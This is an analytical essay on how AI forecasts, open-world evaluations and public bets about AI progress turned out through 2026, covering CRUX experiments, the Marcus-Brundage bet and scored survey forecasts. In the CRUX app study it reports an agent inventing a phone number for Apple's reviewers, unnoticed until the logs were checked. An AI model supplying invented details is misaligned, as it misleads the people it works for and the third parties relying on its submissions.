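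Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A Lean check is excellent evidence that a proof is valid, but mathematicians still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim in words and whether the result is new or interesting. OpenAI warns that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) adds that the Hodge proof did not follow the standard procedure, so it may not have been produced in the same way as the others.

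Whether the joint prediction has failed depends on what "independently" requires. On a loose reading, a person may choose the question as long as the AI finds and proves the answer without help. If even one of the new proofs is correct, original and unaided, AI already has the ability that the authors thought it would lack in 2029. On a stricter reading, the AI must also decide what is worth asking and recognise when it has found something important. A list of finished manuscripts can't show whether it did so or how many attempts failed, and outsiders can't measure the model's success rate without access to it.

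The undemanding reading is closer to ordinary usage, since people credit a student with a discovery even when a supervisor suggested the problem. On that reading, the prediction will probably prove wrong for mathematics, and may be wrong already. Other sciences look different. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tests agents on open research problems, with GPT-6 Astra as the main judge. A submission must meet every item on a list to pass each of two gates, and Astra let none through both. The designers preferred Astra partly for its consistency. It gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade in all four runs, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. But a consistent judge can still be too harsh, and when no submission passes both gates, the pass rate doesn't show which agents came close.

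### An app for breathing exercises

In April 2026, Kapoor and colleagues launched CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project to test AI on work that benchmarks can't capture. Its seventeen members come from universities, government, industry and non-profits, and they disagree about the future of AI. The project runs open-world evaluations, which they regard as a complement to benchmarks. They argue that benchmarks can make AI look better than it is, because any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough for companies to train on. Benchmarks can also make AI look worse than it is, for instance when an agent fails because a CAPTCHA blocks it. In an open-world evaluation, a person can remove such an obstacle and record the intervention.

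The first task was to get an app into Apple's App Store. Besides writing the code, which was the easy part, the agent had to sign the app, put a privacy policy online, complete Apple's forms and wait for human reviewers. The team gave Claude Opus 4.6 a virtual Mac, the necessary accounts and OpenClaw, which let the model run for days. It built and submitted a simple app for breathing exercises in 45 minutes, and Apple approved the app ten days later.

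The agent made two notable errors. It lost track of the login details the team had given it, and a person had to help. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one, which the team found only when it later checked the logs. People stepped in five times in total, but the other four were due to Apple's rules or faults in the set-up. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing.

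The exercise cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent reorganised its work and cut the cost of waiting from $35 an hour to $3. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before publishing, because a spammer who spent a few hours on the set-up could soon submit thousands of apps.

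This result is only modest evidence for choosing between the two views. Nobody on either side had said that an agent couldn't do the task, and Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment never tested whether the agent could deal with a refusal. The invented phone number is more informative because it is the kind of error the joint statement warned about. The agent made it during a mostly competent performance, and it passed Apple's review.

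### Two research questions and six days

In the second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) address the dispute more directly, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave an agent the main research question from each paper to answer, and the agent could not look up the answer. One of the paper's original authors, who had spent months on the same problem, then reviewed the result as if for the conference.

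One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives in use no longer resemble its training data. For each, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of computing credit for its own reasoning, and additional credit for experiments. Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

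The agents could do the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken machines and surveyed the literature without help. They also began with sensible ideas, close to the ones the human authors had started from, but gave up on them too soon. In the first project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. In the second, the agent considered six approaches, dismissed them all within fourteen hours, mostly on weak tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents finished with more than half of their computing credit unspent.

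Over about fifteen rounds, an AI reviewer had never recommended acceptance and had raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, saw the hypotheses become narrower and less interesting as the agent discarded each one.

Before any of this, Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve of their coauthors what would happen. Not all of them answered every question.

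| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will the paper earn at least a "weak accept"? | 30% chance (median) | No |
| Will it contain minor findings of interest to the reviewers? | 60% chance (median) | Yes |
| Will the agent take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not? | 10 of 12 expected it | Yes |
| Will it get stuck in errors that it cannot resolve? | 9 of 11 expected it | No |
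| Will it cherry-pick its results? | 7 of 11 expected it | No sign of it |

The coauthors were right about the research but too pessimistic about the agents' engineering and honesty. The agents abandoned attractive claims when the data didn't support them. Few groups in this debate have recorded their expectations so plainly before an experiment.

### What a rejection is worth

Two papers support only limited conclusions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The comparison is with people who worked for months, not six days. NeurIPS also has a high standard and applies it inconsistently. When the conference sent the same papers to two committees, one rejected about half of those the other accepted. Still, scores of 1 and 2 are well below the level needed for acceptance.

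The choice of model may also have affected the results. The team couldn't use Anthropic's stronger model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its research abilities. They repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. That agent failed in much the same way, except that it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, whereas the first agent had underspent. It also found a realistic dataset, which the first agent had mostly done without.

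Narayanan and Kapoor were on the core team, and the paper states that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They published the reviews and other records so that sceptics could check their interpretation, but withheld some material on the paper that was still private. Outsiders have begun to use the data. *Transect* (2026), a paper on tracking what agents do during very long evaluations, takes its case study from these runs.

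The result fits what Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but it hardly contradicts *AI 2027*, whose agents still need careful management in 2026. The important question is how long the weakness will last. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain overcomes it soon after automating coding. Kirgis and colleagues found a possible way to do that. If AI reviewers can recognise poor research more easily than agents can avoid producing it, a company could improve its agents quickly by rewarding them for satisfying the reviewers. But both papers deserved rejection, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewer has good judgement or would reject everything. Testing it on a mix of strong and weak papers written by humans would be an easy way to find out.

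A reader of the joint statement had asked the *AI 2027* authors whether AI could set off a takeoff by doing 60% to 70% of the work in AI research, such as coding and running experiments, while people still supplied the creative ideas. The mathematics manuscripts and the rejected papers make this question more pressing. AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the progress at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research and how much comes from improving results on measurable targets. If it comes mostly from measurable targets, agents with poor judgement could still speed it up a great deal.

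### The metrics they promised

The two sides ended their joint statement by saying they wanted measures to show which of the two futures was coming before it arrived, and that they were already working on them together ("Stay tuned").

CRUX may be the closest thing to the promised metrics. Carlini commented on the design of its first task, and Kokotajlo and Cotra took part in conversations that informed the project. But Kapoor and colleagues don't present it as those metrics, and no *AI 2027* author is a member. It also couldn't serve as those metrics in its present form, because a metric has to be comparable over time. Kapoor and colleagues say that open-world evaluations are poor at comparing agents, since the same agent may do better or worse by chance on each run.

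CRUX has also produced results more slowly than planned. Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026) said in May that new experiments would follow every one or two months and that several were already complete, although it described only the app. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) calls the shadow evaluations the project's second study. In early September, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their most important essays included only the app and the shadow evaluations from CRUX, when the planned rate would have produced at least three studies. Such studies are slow because each needs willing experts and days of reading. A larger set of shadow evaluations with newer models is planned.

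That larger set could become a joint metric with little extra effort. With enough papers, the share of agent papers that the original authors would accept could be tracked from year to year. Kirgis and colleagues say that such evaluations persuade most when people with different expectations run them. They surveyed their own coauthors before the shadow evaluations. If next time they also asked Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen to estimate the chance of an acceptance by the end of 2027, each new round would test two rival forecasts.

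## Which bets have been placed, and on what terms?

In Kirgis and colleagues' survey, the coauthors who gave an AI's paper a 30% chance of acceptance risked only some embarrassment if they were wrong, whereas the loser of a bet has to pay. The two bettors also have to agree on a deadline, a rule for deciding who has won and, usually, a judge. Narayanan's conditions lack most of these.

The odds reveal something about what each person believes. Suppose someone stakes $1,000 to win $3,000:

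break-even chance = own stake ÷ (own stake + opponent's stake) = 1,000 ÷ 4,000 = 25%

A bet that risks $1,000 to win $3,000 gains $200 on average if the chance of winning is 30% (0.3 × 3,000 − 0.7 × 1,000), and loses $200 on average if the chance is 20%. So the bet is worth making only for someone who puts the chance above 25%, and the opponent should accept only if they put it lower. This assumes that both people care about the money, and that a dollar is worth the same to them whoever turns out to be right.

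### Eight tasks out of ten

Gary Marcus is a scientist and a well-known sceptic of generative AI. Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024. On 30 December 2024, they listed ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* and bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

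Brundage therefore gave Marcus ten-to-one odds, so the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91% sure of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000). Marcus needs only a 9% chance, but they added a note warning readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. While its questions about 2025 were still open, Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* showed forecasters giving Brundage a 14.5% chance of winning.

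The 91% deserves some caution, because both men promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, and the winner only chooses where the $22,000 goes. If Brundage loses, he gives away no more than if he wins, and he might like the charity Marcus picks, so his reputation is probably the larger stake.

A panel that both men accept will decide the result, with broad discretion and months to do it if necessary. The judges have to consider whether AI could do each task at modest cost, which the men put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so AI doesn't fail a task just because nobody saw a reason to attempt it. A separate system for each of the ten tasks would not count, though some tailoring is allowed.

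In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) predicted with "high confidence" that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. He added that he wouldn't be shocked if AI reliably solved none. Jessica Taylor marked him correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, part of her yearly review of such claims. She thought AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task but was far from passing any four. This is one person's brief verdict, not a ruling by the panel.

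The table shows the status of each task in late 2026. Marcus and Brundage expect ordinary adults to manage the first four tasks and experts the next two, while the last four are hard even for the most capable people alive. "Unproven" means only that no convincing demonstration has appeared yet.

| Task | Nearest evidence | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | No credit from Taylor in 2025 | Unproven |
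| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | "Perhaps", according to Taylor | Disputed |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality without invented facts | No credit from Taylor in 2025 | Unproven |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve its puzzles | GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Partly demonstrated |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Forecasts only | Unproven |
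| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Claude's compiler, which worked on the Linux kernel but had basic faults | Scale demonstrated, reliability not |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No credit from Taylor in 2025 | Unproven |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No credit from Taylor in 2025 | Unproven |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts | Disputed |
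| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Lean proofs for many of those manuscripts | Partly demonstrated |

The evidence on games is better than it was a year ago. When Cotra published her 2026 forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she was fairly sure that no AI could yet play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old without special help. But ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzles designed as a test, and "almost any new video game" covers far more. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gave an 85% chance of success on legal briefs by the end of 2027, which is well short of a demonstration.

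Marcus and Brundage made the proof task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had devised it. The AI now has to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all of them right. Each paper relies on results that formal libraries already contain or that a limited amount of extra reading would supply. An AI with a 95% chance of success on each paper would pass only about 36% of the time.

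Even if AI does everything on the list that ordinary adults and experts can do, it will have completed only six tasks, and Brundage needs two more from the last four. The proofs are the most likely, and after that he needs a great book, a great screenplay or a great discovery. One reader told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal, since those three tasks come close to superintelligence. Brundage has almost thirteen months left, but his chances may well depend on how good the judges think a novel is.

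A win for Brundage would be strong evidence for short timelines, and both men agree that it would show real generality. A win for Marcus would be weaker evidence against them, because AI could automate coding and start to speed up its own development without writing anything worth a Pulitzer.

### A mathematician gives up early

In March 2025 Litt was mocking the grander predictions about AI on social media, and the discussion led to a bet with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. Besiroglu bet that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, for no more than $100,000 of computing each. Taylor quotes the odds as three to one in Besiroglu's favour, so Litt had to be at least 75% confident of winning.

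In August 2026, Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported that Litt had conceded, more than three years before the deadline. People who are 75% confident should lose a quarter of the time, so the loss alone doesn't show that he judged badly, though losing so early is more striking. Still, AI's progress in mathematics does little to undermine the normal-technology view, which concerns how long such abilities take to change the rest of the world.

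Two other people have made Litt the judge of their bet. Michael Druggan will win $1,000 from an opponent if Litt says, on 31 December 2030, that AI has generated any interesting mathematical research, and will pay $1,000 if Litt says it hasn't. This rule is very easy to apply, but the result depends entirely on what Litt finds interesting.

### Fifteen per cent growth, or a normal economy

The largest of these wagers is on economic growth, for which Narayanan and Kapoor have set no threshold. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 between them against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) states that MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15% within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. At these stakes, his side would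 break even on average if it had a 20% chance of winning.

The terms are unusually careful. The bettors measure growth against the highest output per person reached by a year earlier, so a recovery from a slump doesn't count. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and returned to 100 a year later, it would have grown by almost 18% that year, but MacAskill's side would win nothing. Only humans count as persons, even if official statistics one day include AI. If the growth figure lands between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the government's third estimate. A neutral arbiter will settle any dispute. The weak point is that nobody has put money aside, so the winners will have to trust the losers to pay.

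In February 2026, Fredrik deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that the economy would still be normal on 14 February 2029 (*I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*). Nobody has accepted the offer. The play-money prediction market Manifold reproduces deBoer's seventeen conditions in *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, and he loses if any one of them fails. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, total output must be within −30% to +35% of its February 2026 level, and no official occupational category may lose half its jobs.

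Most of the ranges are very wide. Unemployment could reach 17%, or American share prices could fall by half, and neither alone would make deBoer lose the bet. But the limit on growth is tighter than it looks, because labour productivity must not grow by more than 20% over the three years, as well as by no more than 8% in any one year. He also loses if any one of the seventeen conditions fails. If each had a 97% chance of holding and they were independent, all of them would hold only about 60% of the time. The Manifold market gave him a similar chance that month, 61%, and the economist Arnold Kling gave him about 60% in *AI and the Economy*.

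Most of the doubt was about the condition on occupations, which Kling also criticised. The official statistics list both broad groups and narrow occupations, and deBoer didn't specify which he meant. If a narrow one such as interpreters and translators counts, he could lose even if the rest of the economy carried on as usual. He could also lose because of a war or a pandemic, since none of the conditions mentions AI.

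According to deBoer, as summarised in TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), Alexander proposed ten years instead of three. DeBoer took this as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. That reading is too harsh on someone who thinks the disruption will probably come, but perhaps not by 2029. Still, Alexander could have kept the three years and asked for better odds. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of upheaval by 2029 should accept a bet of $1,000 against $3,000.

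Vasco Grilo, who says he mostly sees AI as normal technology, has had more luck finding opponents. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 kUSD* describes his $2,000 bet on whether US unemployment will rise above 8%. He has also floated, but not formally proposed, a bet in which he would pay $10,000 if unemployment averaged more than 8% in 2027 and collect $5,000 otherwise. A taker would need to think the chance was above a third. Grilo's median forecast for unemployment that year is around 4%.

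Some bets about AI do not divide the two camps. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt stakes $5,000 against $25,000 from Marcus (not Gary Marcus) that the market will crash by the end of 2026. The bet breaks even at a 17% chance of a crash. Remmelt puts the chance at about 25% and Marcus at about 4%, so both expect to profit. Both think AI will develop more gradually than *AI 2027* suggests, but they disagree about the industry's business prospects. Remmelt will probably lose, after a year in which the leading companies' revenue multiplied.

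In 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, and Gary Marcus challenged him to bet. Marcus (2024) reports in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million. There is no sign that Musk accepted. Taylor graded a similar prediction by Musk for 2025 as "mostly false".

### The AI 2027 team's own bets

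The AI Futures Project has invited bets since it published its scenario. Its *About Us* page asks people who disagree with a forecast to propose a bet. It also offers $100 to anyone who finds an error and at least $250 to anyone who changes the team's mind on an important forecast. The page lists Marcus and Brundage among the scenario's reviewers.

Within weeks the *AI 2027* team had confirmed two bets. In one, Diego Basch bet the team $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, with Guillermo Rauch as judge. Those odds suited Kokotajlo better than Lifland, whose median forecast for the milestone was 2030.

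Jan Kulveit bet that the scenario would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post, "What 2026 Looks Like". If the scenario is judged at least as accurate as the post in April 2028, he pays $800. Otherwise he receives $100. The judges will come from a list of three people, including Tetlock, and the three best AIs at the time. At these odds, Kulveit needs about an 89% chance of winning to break even, and the team needs only about 11%. The team member who announced the bet disagreed with Kokotajlo about it and wrote that "we're basically giving money away to Jan". Taken literally, this means the team member gave his own team's scenario less than an 11% chance of matching the earlier post's accuracy.

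The team soon found that most offers depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. Since several such bets would all test the same forecast, the team asked instead for conditional bets about what would happen if the explosion came.

No bet is known between Narayanan or Kapoor and any of the *AI 2027* authors. Narayanan's dislike of narrow questions may be part of the reason. But the two sides have jointly stated that strong AGI within a decade would refute the normal-technology view. That statement provides most of the terms for a bet, though they would still need to add a judge and a stake.

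### What is the money worth afterwards?

Winnings are worth less to someone who expects AI to have made everyone rich by the time a bet pays out, and nothing to someone who expects it to have killed everyone by then. If that is right, short-timeline forecasters can sincerely believe their forecasts and still refuse to bet on them.

In the growth bet, for example, suppose a dollar is worth only half as much to people in a world with 15% growth. MacAskill's side then stands to win the equivalent of $120,000, not $240,000, and its break-even chance rises from 20% to 33% (60 ÷ 180). The break-even chance for Moll and Ho also rises to 33%, because they would be paying with money that had become less valuable to them. People can still bet on growth, but the bet now separates those who give explosive growth more than a 33% chance from those who give it less. A forecaster who puts the chance at 25%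 could reasonably decline.

Bets on extinction differ from other bets because nobody could collect after an extinction, so the optimist usually pays first. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) says he has given Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will return $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan, an economist, made a bet on the same terms with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017. Colbourn has also accepted a €10,000 bet with Grilo on whether AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Colbourn thinks AGI is at most five years away and would carry about a 90% chance of doom.

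Paying in advance makes such a bet possible, but it also makes the bet a loan. Colbourn has to repay double in under four years, which is interest of at least 19% a year above inflation, compared with about 6% for Yudkowsky over twelve years. A bank would charge him less, and he wouldn't have to repay it either if the world ended. Spending any savings he has would be cheaper still. However sure he is of doom, he could have more money to enjoy now without the bet. His acceptance therefore shows that he is willing to back his view in public, but not how likely he thinks doom is.

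Caplan thinks pessimists would borrow heavily to enjoy the final years if they took their own view seriously, and he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This argument works best against people who are nearly certain of extinction. Someone who puts the chance at 20% has, by their own estimate, an 80% chance of having to repay the debt. When Grilo offered Cotra a bet, he asked whether any terms would be good for both of them, given that he could invest his money and she could take out loans.

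The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to repay years later, perhaps after spending the money, which helps keep the stakes small. People who expect transformation and not extinction can more simply bet on something that happens before the transformation. Basch and the *AI 2027* team should be able to settle their bet while $100 still buys roughly what it does today, because even in the team's scenario AI takes about two years to go from mastering coding to automating most of the economy.

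## How did other forecasts registered for 2025 and 2026 turn out?

Survey forecasts are easier to compare than bets, because respondents all answer the same questions while bettors set their own terms. At the end of 2024, Sage, which runs the website AI Digest, asked people to forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025, and 421 responded.

According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, most of the forecasters came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The results therefore mostly show how well people with views close to those in *AI 2027* could forecast one year ahead.

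| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
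| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The worst miss was on Cybench. Many respondents had based their forecasts partly on the mistaken belief that companies would avoid publishing a high score because it would suggest dangerous hacking ability.

Epoch AI could not explain why scores on SWE-bench Verified fell short of the forecast, because it thought only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. OpenAI's later audit found faulty tests in about 16% of the problems, which probably explains much of the shortfall.

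People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says one would "naively" conclude that AI is on track for the forecasters' median date of 2030, because they were about right on benchmarks. The two groups' similar forecasting scores undercut that conclusion. Someone can expect benchmark scores to climb quickly and still think, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that they are weak evidence about useful work.

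Larsen came 16th and Kokotajlo 41st of the 413 people on the leaderboard. Kokotajlo was at a disadvantage because he answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that people who answered after the announcement were generally more bullish. Among the 138 who answered before it, Kokotajlo came eighth. Lifland chose the scoring method and kept his own place private.

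Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Their average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

### The money came faster than anyone expected

Part of the error on revenue came from Sage's starting value of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The true total that December was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose almost fivefold in a year.

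Revenue also exceeded a later assessment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had suggested that AI revenue would reach a rate of about $100 billion a year. A two-year scorecard of his essay, *Situational Awareness* (2026), put revenue well below that, at no more than about $60 billion in March 2026. By September, press reports put the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic alone at about $135 billion. A prediction in the annual State of AI Report that funding for humanoid robots would trail off in 2025 also missed, because funding rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion.

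This revenue is some of the better evidence against slow diffusion, since customers rarely pay billions for something they don't use. But the evidence is limited, because revenue doesn't show whether a firm has reorganised its work around AI or just bought its programmers a better tool. Some respondents had expected job losses and safety fears to make AI a leading national concern in 2025, but the public's priorities hardly changed.

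### Predictions that people volunteered

Most of the predictions for 2025 that Taylor graded overestimated AI. One person, for example, predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, but the best model got 37.2%. Taylor warns that people who expect little from the next year seldom say so publicly.

Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marked this false "in the relevant sense", because lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. By May 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code.

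The predictions for 2026 have had mixed results. The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser expected models to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, which supports him if that rate is high enough. Peter Wildeford, who came 14th in the survey, thought that a data centre of at least one gigawatt would very likely be fully operational by then. He seems to have narrowly missed, since in September Epoch AI listed xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest, at about 946 megawatts. Elon Musk said that digital superintelligence would arrive in 2026 "for sure" if it didn't come in 2025. His deadline is less than four weeks away.

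### Cotra's year

Ajeya Cotra, whose questions prompted most of Narayanan's conditions, came third in the survey. She was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her revenue forecast of $17 billion was too low, as Sage counted $30.5 billion. She pointed out that people are usually said to make the opposite mistakes, underestimating benchmark results and overestimating usefulness.

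In January 2026 she published a longer list on Planned Obsolescence, with ranges for most of the numbers.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Median (20th to 80th percentile) | Latest evidence | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon | 24 hours (15 to about 40) | At least 16 hours in May | Probably too low, but hard to measure |
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | 167 in September | On course |
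| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion ($60 billion to $300 billion) | About $135 billion without xAI | Too low |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 2% (1% to 7%) | December poll still to come | Open |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | +4 points (−10 to +8) | Year-end poll still to come | Open |

Cotra, who had since joined METR, abandoned her time-horizon forecast within two months. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. She now expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

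Her reason was that long projects are easier to split up than short ones. Several people can write different parts of a month-long programming project at once, but they can't usefully share the debugging of a single failed test. If AI can reliably do 80-hour tasks, AI managers might be able to split a project of any size among AI workers. She doubted that this would fully work, because splitting up a six-month project well might take two months. The new forecast is probably closer to the truth than the old one, but it is much harder to grade because it is far beyond what METR can reliably measure.

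Cotra also chose five pairs of tasks, and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier task in each pair during 2026 and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. These are her own verdicts from 13 August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

| Area | Easier task | Verdict | Harder task | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Slay the Spire 2, as well as a top player | Not met |
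| Logistics | A children's party for about 20 | Unclear | A wedding for 100 | Far off |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Close | A festival-standard film of over ten minutes | Not met |
| Designing games | A simple two-hour visual novel | Probably met | A ten-hour game as good as an admired one | Not met |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Met | A paper fit for a top journal | Met "in spirit" |

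Two of the results were clear successes. Anthropic's Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours in June, and several AIs earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July, a year after every model had failed the contest's hardest problem. Whether the mathematics paper counts as a success is less clear, because several people told Cotra that AI could do the mathematics but couldn't explain it well enough to publish. Litt conceded his bet on papers of *Annals* quality in July, which is a reason to count it.

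Cotra had Fable and OpenAI's Sol do much of the checking. Fable concluded that an AI had probably organised a party without anybody writing about it, but Sol disagreed. Cotra was sure that no AI had planned a wedding, because she would have heard about the first one.

She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her forecasts may have been more accurate than that suggests. Her probabilities imply about five successes by 31 December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). In August, AI had clearly reached two milestones and arguably reached two more. If it also makes the short film and organises the party, the total will be six, counting the two arguable ones, which is close to the expected five.

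She also gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, meaning the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. Other forecasters told her this was a bit high, but in March she decided it was about right because she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled it out. It is very unlikely now, because METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic found that AI working alone still contributed little. A miss will hardly count against her, since someone who had said 1% would have given the correct outcome only 1.1 times the probability she did (0.99 ÷ 0.90).

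### A country of geniuses by March?

In a March 2025 blog post about its recommendations to the White House's science office, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It was more cautious in the recommendations themselves, writing that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic described powerful AI, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", as matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields and being able to work by itself for days or weeks.

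In autumn 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set out how to check Anthropic's prediction in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He inferred that powerful AI could fully or almost fully automate AI research, most scientific research that people can do remotely, and most remote office jobs. The prediction has failed if AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He assumed Anthropic meant a chance of about 50%, because its wording varied, and his own estimate was 6%.

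He didn't want to wait until 2027 for an answer. He compressed the sequence of events in *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length, so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027, and worked backwards to what people should see before then.

| Date | What Anthropic's prediction would require | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers work 1.8 times as fast, and AI usually completes day-long tasks | Roughly reached, probably some months late |
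| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast, and two-week tasks | Not shown |
| September 2026 | 5 times as fast, and most tasks of many months | Not met |
| December 2026 | AI does all research engineering | Not met |
| February 2027 | AI does all AI research | Not yet due |

The first row relies on estimates. Using Greenblatt's ratio for typical company work, METR's 16 hours in May would correspond to five to eight hours, about a working day. Kokotajlo's estimate that AI doubles programmers' speed also fits that row, but the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would put the company between the June and September rows. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt questioned what that number meant and said he would "radically shorten" his timelines if the productivity gain were real.

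One of Greenblatt's milestones came early. He had forecast that AI would complete large software projects that are easy to check, such as rewriting a compiler from scratch, in October or November 2026. Claude wrote a flawed C compiler in February of that year. Greenblatt had expected AI's time horizons on such tasks to be about four times longer than on METR's tasks, but they were about twenty times longer. AI reached this milestone long before the others, so it was a poor guide to how close they were.

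He himself forecast that AI in December 2026 would look like the March row. AI seems to have got there by the summer, so progress was faster than he expected but slower than Anthropic predicted. He had said in advance that in this case he would move his dates earlier and Anthropic should probably move its dates later.

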